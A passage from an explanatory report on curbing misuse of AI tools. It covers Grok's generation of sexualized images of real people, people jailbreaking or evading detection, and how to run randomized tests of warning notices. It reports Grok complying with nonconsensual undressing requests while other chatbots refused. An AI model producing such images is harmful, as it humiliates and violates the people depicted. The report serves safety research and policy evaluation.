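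The restrictions that X announced on 14 January came too late to explain most of that drop, but X may have added safeguards before announcing them. The paywall could also have changed who was using the feature. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*. Subscribers may be more cautious because a payment is easier to trace than a free account.

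The restrictions also left users other ways to generate explicit images. Grok's separate app remained free, and AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that most of the 2,000 user conversations AI Forensics examined on 19 January showed nudity or sexual activity. Without a similar sample from before the restrictions, we can't tell whether these users had moved from X. Even on X, according to a report by The Verge that TechSpot cited, people in Britain could still use free accounts to undress real women in images.

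The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 about two weeks later. With so few requests, that decline could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a provider can block them.

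In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. The European Union's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect only in the first week of December (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026), so it is too early to measure its effect.

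### Models that people run themselves

Even a perfect block on Grok wouldn't stop people from running open-weight models on their own computers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, names the image model Stable Diffusion and the video model Wan among the technologies that have made sexual deepfakes a greater threat. People can download versions of both.

Downloading a model takes some skill and suitable hardware, but once it is running, each further image takes very little effort. Suppose the setup takes $60 worth of effort and a person values each image at $3. The setup is then worthwhile only for someone who wants more than 20 images. Blocking the easy tools should therefore discourage casual users more than committed ones.

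But casual users don't have to install anything if someone on 4chan will make the image for them. In a sample of 1,000 threads from its request board, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found that 86% of the opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake, most of them apparently of private individuals. A few skilled people can therefore remove the obstacle for many others. The companies that run chatbots can't stop them, so the authorities would have to act against the forum or the makers.

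### Legal streaming

A permitted alternative can reduce violations if it gives people most of what they wanted. In a 2010 article, Danaher and others found that when the American network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes shop in December 2007, piracy of those programmes rose by about 11%. When NBC put them back the next year, piracy fell by less, and that fall could have been due to chance. People who had learned to pirate during the gap may have seen little reason to stop.

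Miguel Godinho de Matos, Pedro Ferreira and Michael Smith tested streaming more directly in an experiment published in 2018. A telecommunications company gave 45 days of free films and television shows to randomly chosen households that had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. On average, these households were just as likely to use BitTorrent as those not chosen, but households whose tastes matched the selection became 18% less likely to use it.

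The experiment is probably a better guide to what to expect than the long decline of file sharing, which had many causes. It also shows that a free alternative isn't enough if it lacks the film people want. The researchers estimated that these households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a library as large as Netflix's American one, so price would remain an obstacle for many.

A provider that bans erotic fiction could similarly allow it for adults who prove their age. Users who only wanted such stories would no longer have a reason to jailbreak the model. Violations would fall partly because the rule had changed, which is a good result if the provider decides that the stories do no harm. But a provider can't offer an acceptable version of a sexual deepfake of a classmate. A picture of an invented person might satisfy someone curious about the technology, but not someone who wanted to humiliate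 the classmate.

### Approved tools at work

Employers can offer staff an AI tool with better protection for confidential data. In KPMG's survey, more employees used free public tools than employer-provided ones, which suggests room for improvement. The survey can't show what would happen if an employer introduced a tool, because it compared different people at one point in time.

Approving a tool also reduces violations by definition. If 100 employees secretly use a public chatbot and their company then approves it, the number of violations from that use falls to zero, even if they keep pasting in the same client files. To learn whether its data are safer, a company should count how often confidential material still reaches unapproved services. It could give the approved tool to half of its departments first and compare their counts with those of the rest.

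The approved tool also has to be able to do the work. An employee who needs to analyse a long contract won't stop using a public chatbot if the approved one accepts only two pages. One of the blind and low-vision professionals felt they sometimes had no choice but to use AI, and a suitable approved tool would let them do so without breaking policy.

### Access for verified researchers

People who test computer security or study diseases sometimes need answers that a provider has good reason to withhold from the public. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes one solution, which is to offer two products with the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

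Such a scheme could remove a common reason for jailbreaking and make the excuse of necessity less convincing. It could also let the provider keep strict safeguards for everyone else without blocking as much legitimate research. But a slow or demanding application process would itself be an obstacle. Someone like log4j, who was studying a television at home, may not belong to an organization that can apply.

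Verification also makes an account more valuable to steal. The attackers in the ShinyHunters case used stolen keys to AI services, and a key to a less restricted model would have been more useful to them. A provider would therefore have to keep monitoring accounts after verifying them.

It is still unclear how verified access affects misuse. A low rate of violations among approved organizations would prove little, since the provider chose them because they seemed trustworthy. It would be more useful to compare approved applicants with similar ones still waiting for a decision. If the scheme works, those with access should try less often to get around the safeguards on the public model.

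## How can an AI provider test whether a measure works?

The most reliable test is a randomized experiment that compares a new measure with the existing one. Social media companies have run such experiments on hundreds of thousands of people. An AI provider could do the same, but it would have to make sure that fewer recorded violations meant fewer actual violations.

### One study from start to finish

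Suppose a provider wants to know whether a better notice would stop more people from breaking its rules again. The usual notice might be a warning that leaves the account open, like those described in OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* The new notice could also name the rule and the conversation that broke it. Or it could let people erase a first strike by completing a short exercise, an idea from Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*. Millions of people have removed strikes this way, but that doesn't show that they behaved better afterwards.

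The study would have four steps:

1. The provider's system flags a user for a first minor violation, such as asking for erotic fiction that the policy forbids.
2. A computer randomly assigns the user to the usual notice or the new one.
3. The provider records whether the user breaks the policy again in the next 90 days.
4. The provider compares the share of repeat violators in the two groups. Everyone stays in their original group, even people who ignored the notice or stopped using the service.

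The study should exclude severe violations, such as requests for weapons instructions or a sexual image of a classmate, because they need immediate action regardless of which notice might work better. Social media companies make the same distinction. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, a single post of child sexual exploitation can be enough to disable an account.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. Twitter used a similar method of assignment, randomly assigning 219,052 people when each first wrote such a reply, so the study left out people who would never have triggered the prompt. Over six weeks, the group that got prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. Their total number of replies did not clearly change, so replying less overall does not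 explain the drop.

The 90 days matter because a notice may work only briefly. *Short of Suspension* (2021) tested messages warning Twitter users that hateful language could get them suspended. The most politely worded messages cut such language by 15 to 20%, but the effect faded within a month, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). A two-week study would have missed that decline. The provider should therefore report each month's results as well as the total.

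### How many users the study needs

The provider first needs a rough estimate of how many users reoffend after the usual notice. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, reports that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. A reoffence rate of 20% is therefore a reasonable starting guess, though chatbot users may differ and 90 days gives them longer to reoffend.

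The provider must also choose the smallest improvement worth detecting. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise against basing this on the largest effect anyone has published, because published effects tend to be exaggerated. Suppose the provider would adopt the new notice if it cut repeat violators from 20% to 18%. The number of users needed in each group is

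*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ is 0.20 and *p*₂ is 0.18. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the notices worked equally well, the study would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that if the new notice really cut the rate to 18%, the study would detect this 80% of the time. The calculation is then

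*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,030,

or about 6,000 users in each group. Raising the power to 90% would take about 8,100. Detecting a fall to 19% would take about 24,600, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

A test should be able to detect small effects. In the Twitter experiment, 37.9% of the control group and 36.3% of the prompted group went on to write a second offensive reply, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A large AI provider could probably find enough users to detect a difference of that size, since minor first violations are presumably more common than the millions of bans reported in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

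A study of 6,000 users per group would still give only a rough estimate of how well the notice works. If the measured rates were exactly 20% and 18%, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. A provider would need a larger study to judge whether the benefit justifies a long educational exercise.

### When users hide their violations better

Warned users may learn to disguise their requests instead of giving them up. In this example, the new notice doesn't change how many people reoffend, but it makes them harder to catch.

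| | Usual notice | New notice |
|---|---|---|
| Users who break the policy again | 20% | 20% |
| Share of them that the system detects | 80% | 70% |
| Recorded repeat violators | 16% | 14% |

With 6,000 users in each group, the fall from 16% to 14% would be statistically significant. A larger sample would only make the provider more confident of a false conclusion.

Some Twitter users responded to the prompt similarly. Users edited 22% of the replies that triggered it, and Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 of these edits by hand. In the sample, 37 edits made the reply less offensive, but 18 only masked a swear word, for instance with asterisks. This suggests that users masked swear words in about 4% of all the replies that triggered a prompt. The same software chose which replies to prompt and measured the 6.4% fall, so any masked reply it no longer flagged would have counted as an improvement.

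*Can Humans Detect AI?* is a weaker example. Writers who expected an AI detector copied from the chatbot about as much as other writers, but judges picked their text as the human one 54% of the time. The study had only 21 writers, so a few good pieces could explain the difference.

To guard against concealment, the provider can have people review a random sample of users from both groups, including users the system never flagged again. The reviewers must not know who got which notice, because their hopes for the new notice could influence their judgement. They then check how many of the violators they found were also caught by the system.

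By the same formula, a provider needs about 290 violators in each group to tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. If 20% of users reoffend, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 1,450 users per group to find that many. The provider can then correct each group's recorded rate by dividing it by that group's detection rate. In the example, 16% divided by 0.8 and 14% divided by 0.7 both give 20%, so the apparent improvement disappears.

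Reviewers also make mistakes. When three researchers independently labelled the 100 edited Twitter replies, all three chose the same label for only 69. The provider should therefore have at least two people judge each case, and should report how often they disagree.

### When users would have stopped anyway

Providers flag people when they are behaving worse than usual, so their behaviour will tend to improve afterwards whatever the provider does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves.

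Suppose 10,000 users each have a 10% chance of breaking a rule in any month. In January, about 1,000 of them break one and get a notice. In February, those 1,000 each still have a 10% chance, so about 100 break a rule again. The number of violators in this group has fallen by 90%, even though the notice had no effect.

This makes it hard to credit Facebook's warnings for the 80% who didn't reoffend. Bickert takes the figure to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. She may be right, but she gives no figure for similar people who received neither, many of whom might also have stopped.

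The same problem made a programme for young offenders in Illinois look very successful. Their contacts with the police fell by 71%, from 60.5 a month per 100 youths before the programme to 17.7 afterwards. In *A Reanalysis of UDIS*, McCleary, Gordon and colleagues (1978) attributed most of this drop to the youths growing older and to regression to the mean, because judges had chosen them when their records looked worst. The figures after the programme also left out 103 youths who had been among the most active offenders. In two earlier experiments with control groups, offending had fallen by about 80% with or without the treatment.

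*Health Care Hotspotting*, a randomized trial of a programme for patients who were often in hospital, shows how large the error can be. Comparing the six months before and after patients enrolled suggested that the programme had cut admissions by 38 percentage points. But 62.3% of its patients returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

A comparison group solves this problem because regression to the mean affects both groups equally. However, comparing two notices can't show whether the usual one works better than none. The provider would need a third group that gets no notice after a minor violation. It shouldn't count that violation against those users later, since they were never warned.

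### When users move elsewhere

A user who switches to a new account to break the rules can appear to have stopped. Suppose 20% of users in both groups reoffend, but the new notice leads one in ten of them to do so only from a new account. The provider will then record a reoffense rate of 18% in the group that saw the notice, so the notice will appear to work even though it stopped no one.

The provider can reduce this error by linking accounts that share a phone number or a payment card. If it gives the researchers only a hash of each number, they never see the original. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) used hashed IP addresses to connect conversations that probably came from the same person. These links are imperfect because students in one dormitory may share an address and one person may use several. The provider should link accounts the same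 way in both groups, use the links only to count violations, and delete them when the study ends.

Linking can't reveal a move to another company's chatbot, but a provider can ask both groups about it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment that changed which posts people saw, surveyed 4,236 people in the treatment group and 4,151 in the control group about time spent on other video apps. People may hide a move, but the comparison is still useful if both groups are equally candid.

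The provider should also measure total use. In the same experiment, people who had engaged most with toxic posts shared fewer of them, but also fewer posts altogether. A notice that drives people away will reduce violations on the service, and the provider could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

### When members influence each other

Randomizing individuals works well when people use a chatbot alone, but less well in a company or an online community, where someone who gets the new notice may show it to people in the other group. If they share the explanation, both groups may commit fewer violations, and the notice will look less useful than it is. If they share a way to avoid detection, recorded violations may fall in both groups.

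The Twitter prompt affected people who never saw it. When people outside the experiment answered a reply that had triggered a prompt, 2.9% of their answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% of answers to similar replies in the control group. An AI provider that expects such effects should randomize by community, so that every flagged member of a workplace or forum gets the same notice.

This takes more users, because members of a community resemble each other and each adds less new information. Naqvi and colleagues give the multiplier as

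1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*,

where *m* is the number of participants in each community and *ICC*, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With 20 flagged users per community and an *ICC* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 11,800 users in 590 communities. With 200 per community, it is 10.95, and each group needs about 66,000 users in 330 communities. Many small communities are therefore better than a few large ones. A provider that randomized just two big forums would learn almost nothing, since any difference could come from something else that happened in one of them.

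### Consent, privacy and unwelcome results

Asking each user for consent would undermine this study. People who know that the provider is counting their violations may behave better whichever notice they get, and those who consent may be unusually cooperative. When Foote and colleagues invited toxic Reddit users to take part in their study, few agreed.

Running the test without individual consent is easier to justify if the provider could reasonably send either notice to everyone. Neither notice should contain a false threat or remove the right to appeal. The provider can say in its privacy policy that it tests safety notices, tell participants about the study afterwards, and let them keep their data out of any publication. It should also decide beforehand what would make it stop the test early, such as a clear rise in violations.

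The wording of a warning must allow for false alarms. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) studied a Japanese app where people, many of them teenagers, chat through avatars. Software flagged users who seemed likely to commit or suffer violations related to sexual grooming, but it couldn't reliably tell possible predators from possible victims. Both therefore got the same message, which said that their way of playing might involve them in trouble and explained why they had received it.

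Someone outside the company should review the plan before the study starts. Twitter's privacy, legal, policy and research departments reviewed its experiment, but all three researchers worked for the company. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two studies on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Yale University approved them in May 2023 and October 2024, but the trials had begun months earlier, so the approvals can't have determined whether Nextdoor could start them.

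Choosing a sample size is also an ethical decision. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical primer* that a medical trial with too many people can expose some of them to needless harm, while one with too few may produce no useful findings. In an AI study, the main harm may be to privacy. A provider can more easily defend reading the private chats of 2,900 people if it has calculated that it needs that many, removes their names first and lets only trained staff see the text.

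The provider should publish its plan before the test and its result afterwards, whatever it is. If it tests 20 notices that make no difference, about one will appear to make a difference by chance, and a provider that announces only its successes will announce that one. A published plan also discourages researchers from searching for a group in which the measure worked. On the Japanese app, the message reduced violations among women but had only a limited effect on men. Takano and colleagues did not predict this difference in any of their five listed hypotheses, so it needs confirmation.

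A company can allow disappointing results to be published, as Nextdoor did. Its two trials each involved 100,000 people and tested a filter that hid offensive content. In the second trial, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but neither trial found that people wrote fewer offensive posts or comments. The researchers decided whether to publish, and they shared their data.

Providers should still report a null result with the range of effects it leaves possible. Grüning and Katsaros say they could reliably detect effects as small as 2% of a standard deviation. But offensive comments were so rare that, in the second trial, this is roughly half the average number per person, so they could have missed a sizeable fall. If a study of 6,000 users per group found 20% repeat violators in both, it could rule out an improvement of more than about 1.4 percentage points. Other providers would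 learn much more from that figure than from a statement that the notice had no effect.
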